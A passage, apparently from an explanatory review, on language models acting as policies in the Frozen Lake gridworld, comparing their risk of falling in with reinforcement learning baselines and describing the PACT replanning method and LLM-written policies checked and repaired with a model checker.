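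On a 4-by-4 lake, four of the five small models tested had a 96–98% chance of falling in, compared with 18% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One of the four was a small DeepSeek-R1 model, which generates reasoning before its answer. The fifth model, Mistral, had no risk of falling in, but like some of the drones, it was safe because it made so little progress. Its policy could reach only four cells, and the shortest path to the goal visits seven.

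This method avoids the sampling problem because the rules of Frozen Lake specify the slip probabilities. To run the same calculation for a real robot, Gross and colleagues would first need an accurate transition model.

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) compares how methods perform on frozen lakes with and without slips. On a 6-by-6 grid, slips cut the average reward of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, from 0.93 to 0.64, and that of SayCan, which uses a language model, from 0.88 to 0.53. The paper's own method, PACT, combines PPO with a small language model and follows the language model's plan until something goes wrong. On slippery ice, PACT replanned 2.85 times per run on average, and its use of the language model rose from 28% to 58%.

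A language model can also write the whole policy in advance, as in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), where it works from a description of Frozen Lake's rules, including the slips. A model checker calculates the policy's exact chance of reaching the goal, and the language model uses the findings to repair the policy, with up to five rounds of checking.
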